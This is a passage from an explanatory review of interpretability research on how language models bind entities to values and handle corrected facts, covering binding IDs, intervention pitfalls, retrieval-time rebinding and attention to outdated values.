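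Other experiments showed how easily an intervention can miss a mechanism. When the researchers swapped the order labels of the people and their containers, the answer did not change, because the pointer and the addresses changed together and still matched. The answer changed only when they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, which kept the old addresses while the pointer changed.

A similar problem arose with stories that included a sentence stating whether one character could see what the other did. This sentence could change the correct answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations of this sentence had no effect, and neither did replacing the activations of the question and the answer position. Replacing all of them together changed the answer. Someone who tested only one place would have wrongly concluded that these layers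 were unimportant.

Prakash and colleagues used only stories for which the model answered correctly, so they learned how it succeeds. A model that gives an old value could be failing at any of these steps or using a different process.

### Why order is not enough in long lists

The evidence for order labels is strongest when there are only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two other mechanisms. They designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

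In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

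| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie", through a direct pointer to it | Pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because activations carry information only from earlier text. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea. To answer who loves tea, the model seems to create a pointer directly to Tim's name. In the flight example, the model would mainly use the lexical mechanism to answer "When does Maria leave?" and rely more on the reflexive one to answer "Who leaves on Tuesday?"

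Copying a pointer and copying the answer can both make the model answer "pie". To distinguish them, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the original prompt did not mention. When they copied the activation at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the activation held a pointer, because the original prompt had no "cod" to point to. When they copied it one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then the activation contained the word itself.

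With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the right position, so the model apparently located the right group only approximately. This may be related to the difficulty that Feng and Steinhardt observed with labels close together, though neither study tested the connection.

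Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

scoreᵢ = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. w₂ and w₃ depend on where l and r fall in the list. N is a bell curve around p, and its width σ depends on p's position. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For groups in the middle of the list, the fitted bell curve is wide, so neighbouring groups score almost as highly as the right one. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group, which compensates for the imprecise positional term.

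The researchers fitted this formula to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour under interventions and tested it on combinations they had held back. Its predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper's figure of 95% agreement refers to this similarity, not the share of individual answers the formula predicted correctly. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that every group was equally likely.

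The evidence is also limited in breadth. The researchers tested all nine models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on two of the ten tasks, but tested only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. They fitted the formula to the same two models.

Long texts weakened the link further. When the researchers added unrelated sentences between the groups, for a total of up to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. Almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A long conversation between Maria's correction and the question about her flight could have a similar effect, although these experiments contained no corrections.

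Other mechanisms can also compete with binding. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she". When the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician, binding leads to "they", a preference for the most recent pronoun (recency) leads to "she", and a stereotype about technicians leads to "he". A mixture of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. In the activations, recency was clearly separable from the other two, but binding and stereotype overlapped. Recency corresponds to the shortcut of answering with the latest weekday, which the questions about Omar and about Maria's first guess would expose.

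### How the labels emerge in training

A model can answer correctly without developing binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The training data used arbitrary tokens in new pairings instead of these words, so a network had to link each entity to the attribute that followed it. The researchers then swapped the binding IDs and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

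With varied training data, it changed in 100% of cases. This fell to 44% when half of the tokens had appeared only as entities in training and the other half only as attributes, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. In a related pattern-completion task, networks for which each token always had the same role in training answered familiar kinds of prompts almost perfectly, but exchanging the role labels changed almost none of their answers. They had apparently learned which tokens usually play which role, a shortcut that works only while those roles stay the same.

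The researchers also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without attention, and got a rate of 100% on the binding task. They conclude that diverse data matter more than the architecture. But these MLPs have no separate activation for each token, so the researchers had to add the ID vector to the network's entire internal state. The result therefore does not show that an MLP attaches a label to a particular word, and Li and Webb leave open how the MLPs do the task. They also caution that large models, with their mixed data and several stages of training, may develop differently. Still, the results are a reason to check each model for binding IDs before relying on them.

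### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. An activation copied from one prompt may not fit the rest of another. Adding an average difference to an activation, or moving it along a chosen direction, can create a vector that never occurs naturally. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the disturbance rather than the information the researchers meant to change.

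The controls in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments make this explanation unlikely for binding IDs. Adding random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers, so disturbance alone was not enough to change them. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original answers, which would be strange if each exchange had simply damaged the model. The "beer" result is even more convincing because it used whole activations from ordinary stories and confirmed a specific prediction.

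Interventions on only part of an activation carry a further risk. Researchers often look for a subspace, meaning a few directions within the activation that carry one piece of information. Makelov and colleagues show that replacing a subspace can change the answer even when the model does not normally use it. Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three internal values and outputs x again:

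internal values = (x, 0, x)  and  output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

In normal use, the network's output depends only on the third value. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher copies information from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention changed the output by making the second value nonzero, which never happens in normal use, and left the third value alone. Yet the result could suggest that the researcher has found where the network stores x.

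They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP. Earlier work had shown that attention heads pass on information about which name is repeated, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays little part. The researchers nevertheless used an automatic search to find a direction in this MLP that carried the information.

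Replacing the direction found by the search reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing the entire MLP activation increased that preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the MLP's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Most of the apparent effect had come from combining this ineffective part with one that was normally inactive. Many such combinations are possible because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's internal activation have no effect on its output.

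These comparisons also work as checks on a direction, which should still have an effect after researchers remove the part of it that later computations ignore. A direction is suspicious if its effect is much larger than that of the whole component that contains it. A direction the search found in the residual stream after the same layer did better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, while replacing the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%.

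The interpretation of the illusion is partly a matter of debate. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their three-value example, the distinction between used and unused directions depends on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries x, and two others become the unused pair. They consider this reading implausible for real language models, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also think directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than those inside an MLP.

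This matters less for the country replacements, the "beer" result and the experiments with 20 groups, which all involved whole activations and so do not depend on having found the right subspace. Dai and colleagues edited one direction by hand, so their result would be stronger with the same checks.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues refer to earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another component. If a backup supplies "Thursday" after an experimenter removes it from its usual place, the answer stays the same, even though the model had been using that place. Replacing several components at once, or keeping the later ones at their original activations, can reveal the effect that the backup hid.

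## What happens inside a model when a fact changes

A model that has bound Maria to Tuesday may then read that she leaves on Thursday. It could work out the new state while reading the update and store the result, so that a later question only requires a lookup (rewriting on reading). Or it could leave the original bindings alone, keep some trace of the update, and combine the two when somebody asks (retrieval-time rebinding).

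If a model rewrites a fact when it reads the correction, an auditor can look for the new fact right afterwards. If it rebinds at retrieval, there may be no updated fact to find at that point, and the model has to apply the correction again for every question. Most of the evidence favours retrieval-time rebinding, but nearly all of it comes from puzzles about objects in boxes.

### What an earlier activation can hold

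A correction cannot change the activations at earlier tokens, so a model that updates a fact as it reads the correction must write a new record of the fact at a later token, such as the full stop after the correction.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, apply this constraint to the entity. In "Maria's flight leaves on Tuesday", the name comes before the day, so the activation at "Maria" cannot contain the day, let alone a correction several sentences later. It can still serve as an address, because its binding ID can match one at "Tuesday" and, after the correction, one at "Thursday".

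A probe's failure to find the day at "Maria" is therefore no evidence of whether the model uses that activation to answer. The activation at the second mention, in "Correction: Maria's leaves on Thursday", can hold a little more information, because the model has already read the word "Correction". But the first token that can represent the whole new fact is "Thursday". Ravulapalli and Chadha tested only facts that stay the same, but this argument follows from the design of transformers, not from their experiments.

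### What the two hypotheses predict

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) states both hypotheses in terms of binding IDs. In its prompts, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T, and an instruction then swaps the items in Box S and Box R. The model has to name the item in Box R, which is now the sock.

Before the swap, Box R and the rabbit share ID 0, Box S and the sock share ID 1, and Box T and the toy share ID 2. A model that rewrites on reading would store a new set of pairs after the swap: R with sock, S with rabbit, T with toy. A model that rebinds at retrieval would keep the original pairs and convert the ID when the question arrives. For a swap of boxes i and j, the conversion is:

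ρ(k) = j if k = i;  ρ(k) = i if k = j;  ρ(k) = k otherwise

When asked about Box R, the model starts from ID 0, converts it to 1, and retrieves the sock, which has had ID 1 since the beginning.

Both procedures give the same answers, and Ravulapalli and Chadha show how little accuracy can reveal even for facts that don't change. Suppose a model retains a fact with probability s, finds it when asked with probability a, and otherwise guesses, with probability b of being right. Its accuracy is then

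p = b + (1 − b) × s × a

Suppose a model chooses between three options and guesses when it can't retrieve a fact. An accuracy of 76% could mean that it retains 64% of the facts and retrieves all of those, that it retains all the facts and retrieves 64% of them, or that it retains 80% and retrieves 80% of those. Transformers may not retain and retrieve facts in separate stages, but the example shows why researchers need interventions to locate a failure.

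The two hypotheses predict different results for an intervention just after the swap. A researcher could run a second prompt that ends with different contents in the boxes, copy one activation from that run into the original run, and ask the model about each box in turn.

| Where the copy goes | Rewriting on reading | Retrieval-time rebinding |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop after the swap | The answers change for every affected box, about as much as with a copy at the answer position | The answers change partly or not at all, because this token holds information about the swap but not the new contents |
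| Answer position | The answer changes | The answer changes |

Both hypotheses predict a change at the answer position, because the model has to assemble its answer there. The two can be distinguished at the full stop instead. Finding no effect there is weaker evidence than finding a strong one, since the model could keep its rewritten record at another token.

### Where the answer comes from

Oh and Demberg made this comparison in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. Copying the activation at the full stop mainly affected the box that the original question was about. Copying the activation at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect that was similar for all three boxes. The model computes the activation at the full stop before it processes the question, so the question cannot be why that activation singled out that box. Oh and Demberg conclude that the full stop carries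 information about the swap rather than a complete list of what is now where.

They also traced three pieces of information through the model with interchange interventions on 300 examples. In one experiment, they changed the sock to a cup, then copied activations from the sock version into the cup version to see which ones brought back the answer "sock". They did the same for the name of the box in the question and the name of the box it swaps with.

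In the later layers, information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" in the opening description to the answer position. Information about the two boxes passed through several tokens before reaching the answer position, and it mattered mainly from the swap sentence onwards. The same pattern appeared with more boxes and with an additional, irrelevant swap.

If the model had written "Box R: sock" into a new record, the word "sock" should have reached the answer through that record. The direct route from the word's first mention to the answer is evidence against this. It is weaker evidence against a record of pointers, in which the model stores after the swap that Box R now refers to the second object and retrieves the object itself later. The model would partly rewrite such a record while reading, and the direct route would still appear. The limited effect at the full stop makes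 a complete record of pointers less likely, though only for that token.

### The heads that carry out the swap

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find the components responsible. They first looked for attention heads that directly influence the answer, then for heads that influence those, and so on for five rounds. They selected the heads by their effects and used the five roles from earlier work on binding as a guide to interpreting them.

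| Group | What its heads appear to do |
|---|---|
| E, binding anchor | Record the identity of a box at its mention in the opening description |
| D, swap position transmitter | Pass information about the box along through the swap sentence |
| C, position updater | Use this to attend to the appropriate earlier box |
| B, dereferencer | Take in the resolved binding at the answer position and determine where the answer is |
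| A, answer retriever | Attend to the object there and raise its logit |

The search found up to 145 candidate heads in Gemma-2-9B. Removing those that contributed less than 1% left 38 of the model's 672 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model ranked the right object first in 89% of 300 new prompts, compared with 100% for the complete model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

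The 38 heads reproduce the model's choices better than its confidence. The right object beat the alternatives by an average of 8.87 logits in the full model and 2.76 in the circuit. The 38 heads came from four of the five groups, with none from Group E. The researchers suggest that the information from Group E may already be in the residual stream, which they left intact. They also caution that the circuit may omit backup components. In three other models from the Gemma and Llama families, circuits of 4 to 11% of the heads reached accuracies of 71 to 91%, compared with 71 to 100% for the full models.

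Group B is the most interesting for corrections because it seems to determine which binding the model uses. Oh and Demberg tested this by copying only the group's attention shares, which determine the positions its heads draw information from, and leaving the content at those positions unchanged. They took the shares from a second prompt that lists Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the swap in that prompt, Box R holds the egg, so the answer is the item listed first, whereas in the original prompt it is the item listed second.

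If Group B selects the place, copying its attention shares should move the model towards the first object of the original prompt, the rabbit. Doing so raised the logit for "rabbit" by 6.79, which would multiply its odds by about 890 if the other logits stayed the same. Copying Group A's attention shares raised the logit by 2.17. In a control, the second prompt had new objects but kept the boxes in their original places. Copying Group B's attention shares from this prompt raised the logit for its answer, "egg", by only 0.26.

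However, the control was unlikely to fail, because the original prompt contains no egg and the copied shares can only change how the heads mix what is already there. The contrast between Groups A and B is better evidence that the choice of place happens mainly in Group B.

The main result can also be read another way. "Rabbit" is the first object in the list, but it is also what Box R held before the swap. The intervention therefore pushed the model towards the old value, and disabling the swap could have the same effect. A second prompt that required the model to look in third place would separate the explanations, because Box R never held the toy. Under either explanation, the attention of a few heads at the answer position can determine whether the model gives the current value or the old one. Further tests by Oh and Demberg suggest that Gemma and Llama models match the labels differently,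 so an intervention designed for one family may not work in another.

### No complete record of the boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied changes other than swaps. They used sequences of up to 12 operations on seven boxes. Each operation put a new object into a box, removed one, or moved one to another box. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete.

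They trained probes on the activations at the final "the". One set predicted which box, if any, each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about, and reached almost 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. At that token, the model had gathered the contents of Box 1, but the probes could not reliably read the contents of all seven boxes. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B.

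The figure of almost 90% overstates what the probes recovered. Most objects are not in any given box, so a probe can score well by predicting "no" nearly every time. In a stricter analysis of CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were actually there.

A model that rewrites on reading wouldn't need to keep everything in one place, though. After "Put the watch into Box 1", it could store the new contents of Box 1 at the box number in that sentence. Tang and colleagues looked for this as well:

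| Where the probe looked | Accuracy | Objects in the box that it found | Share of its positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final "the", CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Box number in each operation, CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in each operation, Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The low numbers in the last column suggest that the updated contents are not encoded at the box numbers. This is the most direct probe evidence against rewriting on reading, but the researchers tested only the last layer at those positions. Their other experiments found information about removals mostly in layers 5 to 10, so probes in the lower layers might have done better.

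The model handled an added object much like those in the initial description. Many of the same heads fetched the answer in both cases, and the same directions in the model's activations indicated the object's position. CodeLlama-13B often listed either the original contents or the added object, but rarely both. The new binding had not replaced the original one, and the two seemed to compete, even though in this case both were correct.

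### A removal mark that reaches too far

After an object is removed, its name is still in the text, and the model has to avoid giving it as an answer. Tang and colleagues compared the logits of objects with and without a removal sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object fell behind the others. This also happened, to a smaller degree, even when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

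They then trained probes to read from a removal sentence whether a given object was in a given box, absent from it or removed from it. In a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read this at both "jar" and "2", and somewhat better at "2". But the model used the information at "jar". Erasing it there, in a single early layer, made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at "2" changed nothing.

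The researchers call the effective signal a remove tag. When the model processes the removal sentence, it adds this tag to that sentence's mention of the jar. The tag applies to the jar regardless of the box, and it suppresses "jar" as an answer to any question. The model does not combine these tags into a running list as it processes later sentences.

In the usual box puzzles, this kind of mark never causes a mistake, because each object exists only once. If the jar leaves Box 2, the model is right to rule it out everywhere. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that models would fail on puzzles in which an object leaves one box but is in another. They wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out. The second column of the table gives a similar conversation about flights for each situation, but they did not test these conversations.

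| Box puzzle | Equivalent correction | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes it from Box 0, where it never was. What is in Box 3? | Omar leaves on Friday. The user says that Maria does not leave on Friday. When does Omar leave? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. An instruction removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | Maria and Omar both leave on Tuesday. The user withdraws Tuesday for Maria. When does Omar leave? | 56% | 27% |
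| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The user withdraws Tuesday for Maria, then says that Omar leaves on Tuesday. When does Omar leave? | 62% | 1% |

The third situation also resembles a user who withdraws a fact and later restores it: "Maria isn't leaving on Tuesday after all," and then, "Sorry, Tuesday was right." If the model marks "Tuesday" after the first message and does not cancel the mark after the second, it will avoid the correct day. The larger model almost never failed when an object returned, so size or training may solve this problem before the other two.

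These errors affect somebody else's fact, or a fact that has become true again, so they are different from old-value errors. A mark that suppresses "Tuesday" everywhere would help the model avoid answering "Tuesday" for Maria after she moves to Thursday. A test that only covers Maria's move would therefore miss the errors, and could give the model a better score because of the mark that causes them.

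The failure rates are harder to interpret because the models were not very good at the basic task, so some of the missing hats and pills may be ordinary omissions. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 12.6% of cases after one operation on it. When continuing a prompt with one removal, it named a correct object first 84% of the time but listed the full contents correctly only 32% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B gave exact answers after one operation 91.3% of the time when the prompt included two solved examples, compared with 28.8% without them.

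A repair experiment makes it more likely that the mark caused the failures. The researchers took the failed cases and erased the mark in whichever single layer worked best. In CodeLlama-13B, the object reappeared in 66% of the failures with the hat, 73% of those with the pill and 24% of those with the peach. In Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 59%, 74% and 50%, though the 50% comes from only a handful of cases. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results with the peach to the order of events. The model also has to track that the return came after the removal, and erasing the mark does not supply that order.

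### Models trained to report every state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) show in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that transformers can learn to keep an up-to-date record as they read, although the results with boxes might suggest otherwise. They trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the new order after every rearrangement, so they could not defer the computation until a question at the end.

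One might expect such a model to take the order after move 3, apply move 4 and store the result. Li and colleagues found no evidence of this. Many of the models instead appeared to combine moves in growing blocks, a method known as an associative scan. In the idealised version, the activation at move t in layer l holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ moves:

- Layer 1 combines move 3 with move 4, and move 1 with move 2.
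- Layer 2 combines these two results, so the activation at move 4 covers all four moves.
- Layer 3 covers eight moves, and layer 7 covers 128, enough for the whole sequence.

This works because the moves can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as their order stays the same. The method leaves a recognisable pattern across the layers. Probes at higher layers recovered the correct order for longer sequences, with the length growing roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In the patching experiments, the higher the layer, the longer the stretch researchers had to restore from the beginning of the sequence to bring back the correct answer.

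Other models first computed whether the rearrangements amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then worked out the rest in blocks. They generally did less well on sequences longer than those in training. In some cases, the order of the training data alone determined which of the two methods a model learned.

Tang and colleagues looked for a related pattern in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. If these models worked through the changes to a box in successive layers, its earlier contents should be readable in lower layers than its final contents. They did not find this, and concluded that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel when the question arrives. They attribute the difference to the box puzzles naming each object in the text, which lets a model look it up without computing every intermediate state. The training goal probably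 matters too, because Li and colleagues trained their models to have the right state after every move.

The tested language models therefore learned retrieval-time rebinding, and the architecture does not require it. A model with different training might instead rewrite the fact as it reads the change, at least for some kinds of change. Li and colleagues leave open whether their models' methods also play a role in understanding situations described in ordinary language.

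### From boxes to spoken corrections

No sentence in Oh and Demberg's prompts says that Box R contains the sock, so the model has to derive this from the swap. But a correction such as "Correction: Maria's leaves on Thursday" states the new pair outright. A model could bind Maria to Thursday in the same way that it bound her to Tuesday, and would then only have to choose between the two bindings. It might never need to convert IDs as in the formula above.

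The model can still choose the wrong value, for example through attention drift, where attention favours old values over the current one when the model produces its answer. In tests by Guo and colleagues, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were old values of the right variable. This fits with a failure to choose the current value, since the model had evidently found the right variable.

The experiments had other limits. Oh and Demberg used boxes named by single letters, single-token objects, and one relevant swap. Tang and colleagues allowed more operations but still used single-token objects and explicit commands. They also found that adding solved examples to the prompt changed some of the internal effects of removal in CodeLlama-13B. An assistant that reads instructions and a long conversation could work differently from the models completing bare text in their main experiments.

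Some evidence from dialogues nevertheless suggests the same. In the eight models that Dokme and Heck studied, a probe identified a value, such as a restaurant's area, in 96 to 99% of cases at the point where the user stated it. At the last token before the model wrote its database query, the probe succeeded in only 18 to 31% of cases. When the researchers gave the model the name of the next field to fill in, accuracy rose to between 62 and 94%, as retrieval on demand would predict. The test covered stated values in general, not only those that a user had changed.

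To study changed values, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. The dialogues in a pair differed only in a closing cue, which determined whether the first value was still current or a second value had replaced it. The researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the first value. On average, this reduced the model's preference for that value, measured as a difference in log-probability, by 14.66 when it was current and by 6.31 when it had been replaced. The update weakened the original mention's influence by more than half, but an effect of 6.31 still corresponds to a factor of about 550 in the odds. The researchers note that this doesn't identify the mechanism that tracks which value is valid.

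*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) complicates the simplest version of retrieval-time rebinding. Ding mainly studied sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Until "ran", the deer seems to be what the man hunted, and the activations at "the deer" reflect this mistaken reading. In 22 models, the abandoned reading made similar structures more likely in later text. This effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. In the two largest models that Ding tested this way, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the activations at the noun removed almost all of the effect.

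Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrects, which are much closer to Maria's case than boxes are. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models, but in most of them the influence came through tokens after the original statement, because the model had already carried the old value forward. Replacing the activation at "Tuesday" in Maria's flight example might therefore leave much of Tuesday's influence intact, and an experimenter would also have to intervene on the tokens that follow.

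## When the current fact is retained but not selected

When a model answers "Tuesday" after Maria's flight has moved to Thursday, its activations may no longer contain the new day, or they may still contain it but the model selects the old one. Fixing the first problem requires better memory, while fixing the second requires a better way of selecting the current fact. Guo and colleagues found signs of the second problem in several open models, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

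### What a probe can read when the answer is wrong

They used CICM's 1,200 preference dialogues, which have 21 possible values, seven for each of three subjects. At the last token before the answer, they took the activation h from the model's final layer and trained a linear probe to name the current value. The probe gives each value v a probability:

P(v) = exp(wᵥ · h + bᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h + bᵤ)

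Here w and b are numbers the probe learns for each value, and the sum runs over all 21. The researchers scored each dialogue with a probe trained on other dialogues. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe picked the current value in 91.2% of dialogues, although Qwen answered only 471 of the 1,200 correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, it picked the current value in 89.7%.

| Average probability the probe gave the current value | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
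|---|---|---|
| When the model answered with an old value | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| When it answered with another subject's value | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Control with shuffled labels (range for both models) | 3.2–6.4% | 3.2–6.4% |

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that probes can score well by memorising words, so researchers also train them on random labels as a control. Guo and colleagues shuffled the current values among the dialogues and retrained the probes. The retrained probes were about as accurate as guessing among 21 values, which would be right 4.8% of the time, so the original result depended on a real relationship between the activations and the current value.

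In both models, the probe was slightly worse at reading the current value when the model answered with the old one. Its score was about 7 percentage points lower than on correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length.

A bigger problem for the Qwen result is that half of the dialogues include an ambiguous remark that the user is "still thinking about" an old value. These dialogues produced 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value errors, so the 84.8% average comes mostly from cases in which the old value was a defensible answer. Qwen may have treated the remark as a return to the earlier choice, while the probe recovered the last explicit update.

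### Could the probe be reading a runner-up?

The final layer is one step away from the logits. If "Tuesday" has the highest logit and "Thursday", the current value, has the second highest, a probe might learn to find the second highest. The current value would then be readable only as the second-ranked candidate.

Neither shuffling the labels nor testing on new dialogues addresses this objection. Shuffling destroys the link between the labels and the runner-up along with every other link, and the runner-up could be just as easy to read in new dialogues. But the current value comes first when the model answers correctly and lower down when it doesn't, so a probe that always reported the second candidate would fail on the correct answers. Many dialogues also contain several old values, any of which could come second. To get about 90% right overall, the probe must have used some signal beyond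 a fixed place in the ranking to distinguish the current value from the rest.

That signal could still be a by-product of the competition between candidate values. Guo and colleagues say their probe recovers information about the task and does not measure what the model believes. Comparing the probe's output with the model's second-ranked value would show how much the probe adds, especially in dialogues with many old values.

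Just before a database query, Dokme and Heck's linear probes could barely identify which of two values applied, and nonlinear probes did no better. This need not contradict the result for Qwen and Llama. In CICM, the question names the subject, so the model has already begun to retrieve that one fact by the last token. In the database task, the model still had to select which fields to fill in. Together, the results suggest that the current value becomes readable when the model starts retrieving it, as retrieval-time rebinding would predict. They give little reason to think that the model keeps an up-to-date list of facts but fails to use it.

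*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) found similar failures in tasks that did not involve corrections, where models failed to report a value they had computed moments earlier. For long texts that require the model to link names and values, the researchers attribute many of the errors to the final step, when the model has to bring the value into its answer.

### From readable to used

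A model may not use a fact that probes can read from its activations, and assuming otherwise is especially risky for the last layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, probes could read the count well from the final-layer activations at the objects, but replacing these activations did not affect the predictions. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activations changed the answer.

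A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features of a model's activations affect its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed different sets of them. Removing features chosen partly using data on their activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

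Guo and colleagues used the probe's weights to change the activation at the answer position. For example, if the model had answered "visual" when the current value was "reading", they added the difference between the probe's weights for those two values. At the final layer, a change 40% as large as the activation removed the original error more often than a random change of the same size, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. Near the middle of the network, the difference was −1.1 points in Qwen and 1.8 in Llama.

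This shows that the direction can control the output, but the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction. Pushing the last layer towards "reading" may just raise the logit for that word, so the test does not show that the model normally uses the direction.

An experiment by Dokme and Heck gives better evidence that old values cause some of the errors. They collected database queries in which a model had used an outdated value, then reran them while preventing later tokens from attending to the place where the user had stated that value. This repaired 17 of 28 errors (61%) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama-8B, whereas blocking random or unrelated text repaired only 7 to 11%. Blocking the current value harmed queries that were already correct, but blocking the outdated value rarely did. The method depends on knowing which value is outdated, so it can help diagnose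 these errors, but developers could not deploy it as a fix.

### How attention differs on failures

If the current value is available, attention is an obvious place to look for the reason that it loses. For each attention head at the answer position, Guo and colleagues added up the attention to the old values, A_old, and to the current one, A_current. The old-value share is

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

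If an attention head gives 12% of its attention to the old value, "Tuesday", 8% to the current value, "Thursday", and the rest to other words, its old-value share is 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%.

Qwen's old-value share, averaged over all heads and adjusted for prompt length, was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0). The difference was largest in the late layers. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.8), which is compatible with no difference.

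Qwen's errors tend to come from dialogues with more old values or a late reminder of one, and these dialogues contain more old text for the model to attend to. Adjusting for length does not fully correct for this. The types of dialogue alone probably don't explain Qwen's difference, because Llama answered the same 1,200 dialogues, gave an old value more than 600 times, and showed almost no difference. But Llama's result also means that this measure can't be used as a general sign of an old-value error.

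The researchers use the term attention drift more broadly than this comparison suggests. They also compared prompts containing a conflicting update with prompts of the same length that had none. In all five models with reliable controls, the update shifted attention and key matching towards the old value, even when the model answered correctly. Drift in this sense is common and often harmless, so detecting it would not show that the model was about to give Maria's old day.

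### Replacing parts of a failed run

To find out which components decide the answer, Guo and colleagues took 120 synthetic prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and paired each with a similar prompt that it got right. If the failed prompt set x to 4, then 7, then 2, the successful one assigned 4 and 7 to two other variables and only 2 to x. The values and their positions stayed the same, but x no longer had any old values. The researchers then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. The table shows how much of the gap between the current and old values' scores each copy restored. A negative number means that the answer moved further towards the old value.

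| What they replaced | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys at the old values | 49.2% |
| Key at the current value | −21.3% |
| Keys at all values | 11.1% |
| Query at the last token | 11.2% |
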